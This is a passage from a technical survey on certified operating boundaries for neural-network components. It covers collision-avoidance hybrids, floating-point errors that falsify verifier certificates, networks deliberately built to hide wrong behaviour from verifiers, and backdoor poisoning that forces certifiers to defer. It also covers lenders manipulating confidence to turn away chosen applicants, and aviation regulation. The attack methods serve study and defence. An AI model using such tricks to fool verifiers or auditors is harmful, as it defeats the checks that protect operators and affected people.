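A fast method based on bounds handled most boxes in about a quarter of an hour, and exact solvers then took two to three days on the rest. Any box without a proof went into the stored extract. In flight, the software would check this extract first and run the network only if the current state was not in any of the stored boxes.

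The networks in the two best designs agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of entries. Christensen and colleagues put these networks at 122 and 218 MB, and the stored extracts at well under 1 MB. They did not release their implementation, so others could not reproduce the result.

### The exhaustive sweep of 2026

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a version that anyone can rerun. It uses HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems by Julian and Kochenderfer for horizontal and vertical avoidance. The researchers ran each network on every entry in its part of the table and stored every entry where the two disagreed, instead of using a verifier.

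The networks were trained and tested on the same table. It contains every input they will ever receive, so the goal is to memorise it. Testing on the training data would normally be a serious mistake, because a network can memorise its training examples and then fail on new ones.

The researchers tried three types of neuron, 2 to 7 hidden layers, and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, and trained every combination five times. The best designs had 3 to 5 layers of 50 to 100 neurons. Training the networks to choose the best advice instead of reproducing all the scores also helped, and for small networks it reduced the typical share of exceptions by a factor of at least ten.

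| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
| Average coverage | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
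| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Average time per answer, without a graphics processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

Both systems fit in 512 MB and are far faster than necessary, since ACAS X updates its advice about once a second. In the vertical system, the exceptions take up over 99% of the memory. The software stores each one in about 280 bytes, although 17 would be enough. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB.

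Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their hybrids with the 4 GiB of a full ACAS X system, which makes the compression look better than it is. Julian and Kochenderfer's own tables for the simplified systems take 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the hybrids are only about eight and five times smaller, respectively. Those tables also store a score for every piece of advice, while the hybrids store only the best advice. A plain list of the best advice, with one byte per entry in a fixed order, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, which is smaller than the hybrid in both cases. Their work shows that the method produces exact agreement, but not that these two systems need a network.

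### One encounter, step by step

Suppose an intruder is 6,200 feet away at a bearing of 40°, with a relative heading of −100°. The aircraft will lose vertical separation in 12 seconds, and the previous advice was "clear of conflict". Both fly at 200 feet per second, the only speed in the horizontal table. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It rounds each number to the nearest value in the table. The neighbouring distances are 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so 6,200 becomes 7,000. The angles come in steps of 9°, so 40° becomes 36° and −100° becomes −99°. The time becomes 10 seconds.
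2. It selects the network and the list of exceptions for "clear of conflict" and 10 seconds.
3. It looks for the entry (7,000 feet, 36°, −99°) in the list. At the average coverage, such a list has about 190 entries.
4. If the entry is there, the system gives the stored advice and does not need the network.
5. If not, it runs the network on the three rounded numbers and gives the advice with the highest output. The sweep has already confirmed that this matches the table.

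Rounding has moved the intruder by about 920 feet, which is large compared with the 500-foot horizontal distance that Julian and Kochenderfer use to define a near collision. The table's grid is finer at close range, with 25-foot steps for distances below 100 feet.

### Boxes and grid points

The 2021 proof covers every state inside the boxes that passed, while the 2026 sweep covers only the table's entries. Without rounding, the sweep's guarantee would apply to almost no real encounters.

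Rounding closes this gap by preventing the network from ever receiving an input that lies between entries. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed this approach for ACAS Xu. Let $q(x)$ be the entry nearest to a real state $x$. The sweep establishes that the system $F$ agrees with the table at every entry, so for every state in the table's range,

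$$F(q(x))=\text{table}(q(x))$$

Whether the table's advice for $q(x)$ is also right for $x$ depends on how the reference system treats states between entries. Christensen and colleagues write that the original systems interpolate, meaning they blend the scores of neighbouring entries. In that case, rounding can change the advice near a boundary between two kinds of advice. Boniol and colleagues, however, describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest entry. If they are right, a hybrid that rounds in the same way would agree with the reference everywhere.

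The older method is also loose near such boundaries. If a box's corners have different advice, as they did in about 13% of boxes, the method allows the network to give any corner's advice at any point in the box, even where interpolation would give something else.

### What "100% correct" means

Christensen and colleagues describe their system's output as 100% correct on the discretised operational design domain. They count advice as correct if it is the same as the table's, and they use this same definition to relate the design to the European aviation regulator's objectives.

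The ACAS Xu tables themselves contain unexpected behaviour. Boniol and colleagues checked them against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had written for the networks, and four failed in at least one of the five tables. Some of these failures may come from faults in the tables, and others from poorly chosen properties. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the table or the property should count as the standard.

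### From a single answer to a whole encounter

Comparing a network with the table checks one piece of advice at a time, but safety depends on the whole encounter. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved the 45 early networks would prevent a collision from every starting position.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found that they would not. The researchers made assumptions that favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows all advice at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

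1. Divide all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million small sets of states.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network, given rounded inputs, would have issued the advice that led to the collision.
4. Repeat until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

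If the search gets beyond that range, it has found an encounter that starts normally and ends in a near collision. Finding one usually took less than a minute. The researchers replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the bearing passed from −180° to 180°. These two numbers describe the same direction, but they are far apart as network inputs.

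Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were still losing vertical separation.

A version with rounded inputs was provably safe when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But the original networks allowed another near collision at 964 feet per second.

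The result applies only to the 45 networks that compress an early ACAS Xu prototype, not to the ACAS Xu tables, HCAS and VCAS, or either hybrid. Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters with the tables, so the near collisions may come from the compression or from the tables themselves. A Safety Net could prevent only those that happen because a network's output differs from the table's.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that earlier HCAS and VCAS networks avoid near collisions throughout an encounter, within narrow limits on how the aircraft move. The horizontal proof assumed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, as they do in the 2026 version. In the vertical system, a pilot delay of three seconds was enough to make near collisions possible in their analysis, because the network kept reversing its advice before the pilot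 had acted on it. They were able to prove safety again after adding a rule against repeated reversals. The 2026 hybrids use new networks, so they would need their own proofs.

### Why the method suits this task

Collision avoidance has two features that make the sweep possible, and few other tasks have both. Each network has only three or four inputs, so a computer can try every combination on the grid. A complete reference also supplies the right answer for each combination.

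Even within aviation, size becomes a problem. HCAS fixes both speeds, while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions with a similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion entries per network for ACAS Xu and 130 million for ACAS Xa, roughly 22,000 and 32 times as many as in their study. They expect a production system to be considerably larger than theirs but do not estimate its size. If 40 horizontal networks kept their coverage of 99.65% and each exception took 21 bytes, the exceptions alone would need about 3.5 GB, far more than a flight computer has. A production version would need much higher coverage or a better way to store the exceptions.

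The same two features allow exact compression without any learning. Boniol and colleagues turned each ACAS Xu table into a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The five diagrams take about 12 MB in total, compared with 4.7 GB for the tables, and match the tables at every entry. On a desktop computer, computing an answer took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 for the early networks.

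When there are several intruders, ACAS Xu has to combine the scores for each one. The diagrams cannot handle this case because they store only the best advice, not the scores. The networks in the 2026 hybrids have the same limitation, because Christensen and colleagues trained them to pick the best advice and discarded the scores.

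## How a certified boundary fails in deployment

The sweep of the collision-avoidance networks tested a running program, so its result holds on any computer that does the same arithmetic. Most certificates instead describe a network as a mathematical function, which the program only approximates. Such a certificate can be valid for the function but false for the program, even without errors like the wrong verdicts in the 2026 competition or the invalid formula for filtered smoothing votes. Even if the certificate holds for the program, an outsider may be able to force the system to defer, or the system's owner may make it defer on people the owner does not want to serve.

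### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractional numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}=16{,}777{,}216$, but only every second one just above that. If a program adds 1 to 16,777,216, the computer rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of operations therefore matters:

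$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0\qquad\quad(16{,}777{,}216-16{,}777{,}216)+1=1$$

Double precision keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 both times, but it has the same problem at $2^{53}$.

A neuron may add up thousands of products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once. The resulting differences in the sum are usually tiny, so they change the label only if the margin is tiny too or if someone has built the network to amplify them.

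Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed each of 64 images until a verifier could only just prove its label stable. For each dimmed image, they found the point with the smallest margin in the certified ball around it and made random changes there of about 0.0000002 per pixel. They tested five standard ways of running the network on each image. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image inside the ball that the program labelled differently. One fast method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the 82.

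Szász and colleagues built networks that amplify the differences. In a digit classifier, they hid neurons that compute sums like the ones above, and used the results to switch on wrong behaviour. One network labelled 98.11% of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, which reacted to the order of addition, got 0.11% right when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time, with the same software and graphics processor.

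All ten tested configurations of eight verifiers missed both the trigger based on precision and the hardest trigger based on order, although the order-based one never fired in the eight environments tested.

Many of these verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the exact result. It may not contain the deployed program's result, for example if the program adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose the verifier adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216, then subtracts it again. Every step is exact in single precision, so the interval contains only 512. A program that starts with 16,777,216 loses each added 1 to rounding and gets 0 after the subtraction.

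A verifier that uses exact arithmetic can also issue false certificates. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray found false certificates from the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which uses exact fractions. For ordinary networks, these occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less, and a search at the usual radii found none.

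Murray then added a million to every neuron in one layer of the digit classifier and cancelled the effect in the next. This hardly changed the mathematical function, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test digits at the usual radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network that classifies small photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

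All known failures of this certifier at radii of practical interest come from altered networks. A maker who buys or downloads a network is still at risk, because the certifier cannot detect whether it has been altered. Jia and Rinard found failures in ordinary networks at such radii, but they tested a complete verifier, which can prove a claim even when the true margin is almost zero. A Lipschitz bound usually leaves some spare margin that absorbs rounding errors.

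### Changes that void a certificate

A certificate applies to one set of weights and one way of computing with them. Switching to half precision, which keeps 11 binary digits, sharply increases rounding errors. Murray found false certificates for half-precision versions of the ordinary networks at radii up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than the radii in single precision. A new processor or software library can also change the order of addition or introduce a faster algorithm with larger errors.

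Retraining or compressing a network changes the function it computes. The old proof no longer applies unless someone proves how much the old and new networks' outputs can differ, and the original margin is large enough to cover that difference.

The verifier may also have analysed the wrong network from the start. It usually reads an exported copy, and *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) points out that the export can miss parts of the program that did not run during recording. The two versions may also pad images or prepare inputs differently. If a verifier assumes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the deployed program passes values from 0 to 255, the proof covers almost none of the inputs the network receives.

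### Leaving room for rounding errors

One remedy is to demand a larger margin. Murray's new certifier accepts an input $x$ only if, for every competing label,

$$\hat m(x)>L\varepsilon+E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}}$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the program computes, $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the exact margin and $\varepsilon$ is the radius. The allowance $E_{\text{centre}}$ covers the rounding error at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ covers the largest rounding error in the ball. Both are needed because the argument uses the computed margin at $x$ to bound the exact margin there, then bounds the exact margin at another input in the ball, and finally bounds the computed margin at that input. The error bound holds for any order of addition, but the computer-checked proof covers only one order.

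The new certifier rejected every known false certificate and certified nothing at the usual radii for the altered networks. The table shows the share of test inputs it certified for ordinary networks in single precision. For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in double precision to measure rounding errors and the sizes of intermediate values, which gives tighter allowances.

| Task and Euclidean radius | Ignoring rounding in the network | Worst-case allowance | Allowance with measurements |
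|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics, 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters in 62 classes, 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters in 47 classes, 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except on photographs, where the input values are large compared with the radius. A check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. In half precision, the method certifies nothing because the worst-case allowances become too large.

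An older tool, ERAN, also allows for rounding, but the share of the photographs with a correct and certified label fell much further, from 41% to 3%, even though Murray set up the comparison to undercount ERAN's rounding errors.

Jia and Rinard considered a simpler fix, in which the maker verifies a radius of 0.1 and claims only 0.09999. They rejected it because nobody has shown that a margin of 0.00001 covers the rounding error. They suggested instead restricting neuron outputs and weights to multiples of fixed steps. Every product and sum is then a multiple of a known step. As long as the accumulated error stays below half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result on any hardware.

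### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier is a large program optimised for speed, and its code may contain errors. Its developers can have it export a proof for a smaller program to check, instead of proving all of the verifier's code correct.

The two-neuron network from earlier shows what such a proof looks like. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the neurons' outputs. At radius 0.4, any counterexample would have to satisfy

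$$x_1+x_2\le y_1,\qquad x_1-x_2\le y_2,\qquad y_1+y_2\le1,\qquad 0.6\le x_1$$

Multiplying the last condition by 2 and adding all four cancels the variables and leaves $1.2\le1$, which is false, so no counterexample exists. The proof is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1, 2. A checker can confirm it using only multiplication and addition, and can use exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* gives the general rule. When a verifier splits the problem into cases, it needs such a list for each case.

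In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) extended the verifier Marabou to write its proofs in a standard format that an independent checker, Carcara, can read. More than 99% of the proofs passed. PICID gave one unsound answer, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that might have caused it.

Proofs can be very large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that verifiers have to switch off some optimisations to produce them. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer to run.

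The checker also has to be reliable. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker uses floating point, so rounding errors can affect it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents Imarabou, a replacement that avoids floating point and has a formally verified core. According to Isac and colleagues, the only formally verified checker they know of does not support basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks.

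TorchLean, a framework by George and colleagues, uses Lean, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. TorchLean uses the same definition of a network to run it and to reason about it, which removes the export step. However, Lean has not verified the fast code for graphics processors.

TorchLean can also check results from the verifier α,β-CROWN. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, α,β-CROWN divides the region into boxes and exports each box with a bound. Lean checks that every box lies inside the region and that the reported bound is high enough to prove the claim. It does not recalculate the bounds, so a wrong one can pass. The listed checks also do not establish that the boxes fill the region, so a missing box could go unnoticed.

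| Checker | What it establishes | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own checker | Marabou's proofs are valid | Its own code and floating-point arithmetic |
| Imarabou | Marabou's proofs are valid, without floating point | The code outside its verified core |
| Carcara | PICID's proofs are valid, in exact arithmetic | Its own code, and the preprocessing of the network and property |
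| Lean, for α,β-CROWN's boxes | The exported file is consistent | The bounds themselves |
| Murray's certifier | The label is stable despite rounding | About 2,000 lines of Python, and a computer that follows the standard rounding rules |

Only Murray's certifier accounts for rounding in the deployed network. The other tools prove properties of the network in exact arithmetic, so even a perfect checker would accept a true proof about a function slightly different from the one the program computes.

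### Forcing the system to defer

A check at run time can block uncertified answers, but every input it blocks goes to the fallback. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker either supplies the network or slips some examples into its training data, so that a small mark on an input later makes certification fail. The network behaves almost as usual on inputs without the mark, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. The certificates remain valid, but the system gives far fewer answers.

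The experiments used images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The table shows the share of images with a provably stable label after the attacker added 1% poisoned examples to the training data.

| Images and radius | Training | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | Ordinary | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| Digits, 0.02 | Certified | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Digits, 0.05 | Certified | 94.8% | 93.6% |
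| Traffic signs, 0.005 | Ordinary | 38.4% | 13.1% |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | Certified | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The attack seems to fail in the third row, but the outcome may be worse. Networks with certified training labelled only 8.8% of marked digits correctly, averaged over five radii. At a radius of 0.05, the system would therefore have answered on most marked digits, often with a wrong but provably stable label.

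An attacker who controls the training can do more. In one test at radius 0.05, the certified share was 94.1% without the mark and zero with it, although 98.6% of marked digits still got the right label. That is 95 percentage points below the network without an attack. (The paper's abstract attributes a drop of this size to poisoned data, but the largest such drop in its tables is 77 points.)

Three existing defences did not solve the problem. Removing neurons that are inactive on normal inputs raised the certified share of marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% for unmarked ones. The other two defences, which detect hidden triggers, found nothing because they look for signs that a trigger pushes inputs towards one particular wrong label, and this attack favours no label. In *Confidential Guardian* (2025), Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues still described a need for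 defences against such attacks.

An attacker may not need to tamper with training, since tiny changes to the input made the classifier that Chen and colleagues tested reject nearly every image.

The damage depends on the fallback. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain ones to human reviewers. If an attacker puts the trigger into a widely used software library, many harmless apps need manual review at once, and updates stop. In the earlier example of a service with 10,000 cases a day, review work would rise from 50 to 500 hours a day.

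Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the full load. If the fallback is human reviewers, employing enough of them would remove most of the savings from using a learned component. A maker who cannot afford this has to decide in advance what happens when the fallback is full, for example which cases wait and which the system refuses. The problem hardly arises if the fallback is as fast as the component, as with the stored exceptions in the collision-avoidance hybrid. Lorenz and colleagues also call for guarantees that limit how often an attacker can make a system abstain.

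### Deferring on chosen people

The owner of a system can also misuse deferral. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It trains its model to report low confidence on that group, then sends "uncertain" cases into a long review that many applicants abandon. The model's most probable answer stays correct, so auditors who check its accuracy see nothing unusual.

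The audit they propose looks at calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 60% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.6. The auditor sorts predictions into bands by confidence and compares the accuracy with the average confidence in each band. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m)-\text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

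Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in band $m$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. In the loan experiment, the manipulation's target confidence was 0.6 for applicants on whom the model was right 93.7% of the time, a gap that genuine uncertainty would not produce.

A lender may refuse to reveal its model, and an auditor cannot rely on the lender's word for the confidence scores it reports. The method therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. The lender commits to a model, then proves that its predictions on the auditor's reference cases came from that model and that the gap in every band is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

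The table shows the effect of the manipulation on four datasets. The proof times for the two image datasets are estimates.

| Task | Group with lowered confidence | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap in the targeted band | Proof time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 91.71%, 91.78% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.42 s |
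| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.02%, 84.93% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 | 0.73 s |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.91%, 56.98% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 | 333 s |
| Objects in photographs | Willow trees | 83.98%, 83.92% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 | Under 333 s |

Accuracy barely changes, but the calibration error at least doubles. An audit with 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes and 2.8 GB of communication for loans, and almost four days and 1.27 TB for faces.

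The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed such cases, the gap became much harder to see. A milder manipulation is also harder to detect, though it separates the group less clearly from everyone else. Models can be badly calibrated for innocent reasons, so a failed audit justifies an investigation but does not prove discrimination. The audit covers only the committed model. A lender could escape it by using a different model for real applicants, unless the lender also had to prove that each decision came from the committed model.

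This audit tests confidence scores, so it may miss the same abuse in a system that defers when certification fails. Lorenz and colleagues made certification fail on every marked digit while the network still labelled 98.6% of them correctly. An owner could try to do the same to a group of people, and the network might still be well calibrated. An auditor would have to compare coverage between groups and then find out why it differs, since a group with little training data may get fewer certificates even without manipulation.

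## Why a checkable boundary can make a claim credible

A precise boundary makes a claim easier to refute, so others have more reason to believe it when attempts to refute it fail. Murray could prove a robustness certificate false with a single image inside the certified ball that received a different label. If the maker had promised only that the network was "highly robust", the same image would not have disproved the claim.

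### From refutation to expansion

A claim about every input in $R$ is false if one input in $R$ violates the specification, whereas an average such as "99% accurate" is compatible with any single error. Suppose a buyer gives a bounded claim a 50% chance of being true, and an expert search would find a violation 90% of the time if the claim were false. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true rises to

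$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\times0.1}=91\%$$

If the search would find an existing violation only 1% of the time, the probability rises to just 50.3%. Random testing can be that weak, since two million random inputs missed the faults that Uddin and colleagues' verifier found. If the maker claims only that the component "works reliably under typical conditions", no search can change the buyer's confidence much, because the maker could call any failure untypical.

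A boundary also helps the operator monitor the system. Correct answers often arrive late. For example, a hospital may learn only months later whether a scan showed a tumour. The run-time test gives a result for each input immediately, so the operator can track coverage without knowing any correct answers. If coverage was 90% at approval and is 80% over the next 1,000 inputs, the inputs have almost certainly changed, because chance alone typically shifts the figure by about one percentage point. Coverage does not reveal errors inside the region, so the operator still has to check some answers.

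After an accident, investigators can use the boundary to work out who is responsible. If the component gave a wrong answer inside $R$ and the assumptions held, its maker's claim was false. If it answered outside $R$, the run-time test failed. If it deferred and the fallback erred, whoever runs the fallback has to explain why. If a sensor was badly calibrated, whoever agreed to maintain it is responsible. This works only if the parties divide these duties in advance and the system records its inputs.

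Finally, a maker can certify a small region first and add others later, because under the union rule, evidence for a new region leaves the old certificate intact. California applies a similar idea to driverless cars. The state Department of Motor Vehicles regulation *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most carmakers to complete 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended operational design domain before applying for a first deployment permit. To change the permitted operating conditions later, they need 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

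Test miles support a much weaker claim than a proof does. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, we can be 95% confident only that it injures someone less than once every 16,700 miles or so, even assuming every mile was equally risky.

### What a buyer can infer from a claim or from silence

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, explain why sellers might volunteer checkable information even when it is unflattering. In their models, the seller knows the product's quality and the buyer does not. The seller may stay silent or be vague but cannot lie, because someone can check the statement.

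Suppose each maker knows what share of a buyer's cases its component can provably handle, these shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and buyers pay in proportion to the share they expect. If every maker stays silent, buyers expect 50%, so makers above 50% gain by proving their figure. The remaining silent makers then lie between 0 and 50%, and buyers expect 25% from them, so makers above 25% gain by disclosing too. This repeats until every maker except the very worst has a reason to disclose. A maker gains nothing by vaguely claiming "at least 60%", because buyers assume exactly 60%, knowing that a maker with 70% would have said so.

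If nobody can check the figure, a maker whose true figure is 5% can claim 100% as easily as one whose true figure is 95%. Buyers who understand this ignore the claim and still expect 50%. The better makers lose most, because their claims can't set them apart. Reputation can still persuade buyers, and so can a warranty, which Grossman also analysed. But a warranty on a learned component needs a boundary too, or the parties will argue about whether a failure happened under the covered conditions.

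Proofs cost money, which weakens the conclusion. If a proof costs as much as 10 percentage points of coverage are worth, a maker at level $t$ discloses only if

$$t-10>\frac{t}{2},\qquad\text{that is, if } t>20$$

because buyers expect an average of $t/2$ from silent makers below $t$. Makers under 20% stay silent, and buyers cannot tell them apart. For neural networks the cost can include accuracy, as it did for the GloRo network. A silent maker may therefore have a good network that it chose not to make provable, or a verifier that returned "unknown" for a true claim. Silence is a worse sign in the simple model than it is in practice.

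Buyers also have to treat a missing boundary as a bad sign. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) found in laboratory experiments that senders withheld unfavourable information and receivers judged silent senders too generously. This is a reason for authorities to require makers to state boundaries instead of waiting for them to volunteer.

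### Tiny regions, shifted blame and unnoticed crossings

A maker can get almost any claim to hold by shrinking the region. The remedy is to report coverage on the operator's own cases and compare it with the component's cost. If running the component and its test costs \$2 per case and a human review costs \$15, the component loses money when coverage is below 2/15, or about 13%. Average coverage can also be high while coverage is low in the cases that matter. The early collision-avoidance networks agreed with their tables far more often when no manoeuvre was needed than when the aircraft had to turn, so the operator should ask for coverage in each kind of situation.

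A maker can also draw the boundary around the easy cases and blame the operator for everything else. For example, a carmaker can warn drivers not to use the automation in fog, yet let the car keep driving itself in fog. Authorities can prevent this by holding the maker to a claim about the whole system, including the run-time test and the handover. California requires carmakers to attest that their vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves in areas outside the declared domain, so the carmaker is responsible for stopping the car from driving itself across that boundary.

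Assigning the fallback to a person can still shift the blame. A driver who needs five seconds to take over can't be a fallback for a hazard two seconds away, even if the manual assigns them that role. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September 2026 conference of regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

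The hardest problem to fix is a failure to detect that an input lies outside the region. Suppose 5% of inputs lie outside it and the run-time test misses one in ten of them. The component then answers 0.5% of all inputs without a guarantee. If half of those answers are wrong, the system errs on 0.25% of all inputs even if the component makes no errors inside the region.

Makers can avoid the problem by defining the region with something software can calculate, such as sensor ranges or the margin test in a GloRo network. But a margin test covers small changes to pixel values, and the operator may care about fog, dirty lenses or a road layout that changed overnight. The maker can measure how often a detector misses such conditions, but only for the kinds of unusual input that testers thought to include. A boundary statement should therefore separate the conditions that the software checks from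 those that people have to maintain.

### What authorities ask for

Aviation has the most detailed guidance. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), also known as Issue 02, EASA distinguishes the operating conditions of the whole system from those of its learned component, and uses "operational design domain" only for the component. It expects makers to provide three kinds of function:

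- monitoring that detects inputs outside either domain
- a way for the system to keep doing its job when an input is outside the component's domain
- a way to stay safe when conditions are outside the whole system's domain, where it can no longer do that job

EASA notes that monitoring can be relatively simple for inputs such as a few sensor readings but much more complicated for images and language. For images and language, it suggests detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs, though these provide no proof. EASA also asks makers to record data in service and to set thresholds that show whether their assumptions about the domain still hold.

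Defining the domain is harder than requiring one. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a method for defining the domain because, they write, developers get no further guidance.

Another objective requires makers to put a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average error on the developers' data and its average error in operation. If a network errs on 0.5% of the data and the gap is at most 0.3 percentage points, the safety assessment should assume an error rate of 0.8%. EASA points out that these are averages and suggests that makers look for parts of the domain where errors cluster, then restrict use there or add safeguards.

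Christensen and colleagues report that EASA acknowledges the limits from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. Testing also falls short, because aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure.

EASA also asks for requirements-based verification, in which makers check the network against each written requirement. One objective covers the trained network and another covers the version that runs on the aircraft, since the two can behave differently.

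Christensen and colleagues argue that their collision-avoidance hybrid meets both verification objectives, because the lookup table is the specification and their sweep compares every entry. They also argue that the gap is zero on the table's grid. This is their own reading of the objectives, and EASA has not approved the system. Assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The researchers say earlier work has made machine learning compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C for selected uses, such as reading runway signs. EASA will not initially accept learned components at levels A and B. The researchers warn that wrong collision-avoidance advice could be catastrophic, so a real version of their system might fall into an excluded level even though it matches the table exactly.

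In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by August 12. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human supervision. According to Christensen and colleagues, the verification objectives carry over almost unchanged, but the one on generalisation splits in two. Makers would need to establish a limit in advance and also check the finished network. Christensen and colleagues argue that an exhaustive sweep satisfies the second requirement, but they do not say that it satisfies the first, for which statistical limits remain too loose for large networks.

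Industry is writing its own standard, AS6983, through a joint group of SAE and EUROCAE, which set technical standards for aviation. An earlier paper on the hybrid design already maps its evidence to the draft's objectives. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in August 2026, so makers who design to it are following a text that may change.

The EU's AI Act covers many more industries but requires less precision. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and lists backup plans as one way to achieve robustness. Neither article requires a formally defined region or a proof, so a maker could comply by reporting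 measured accuracy and giving a careful description in words.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

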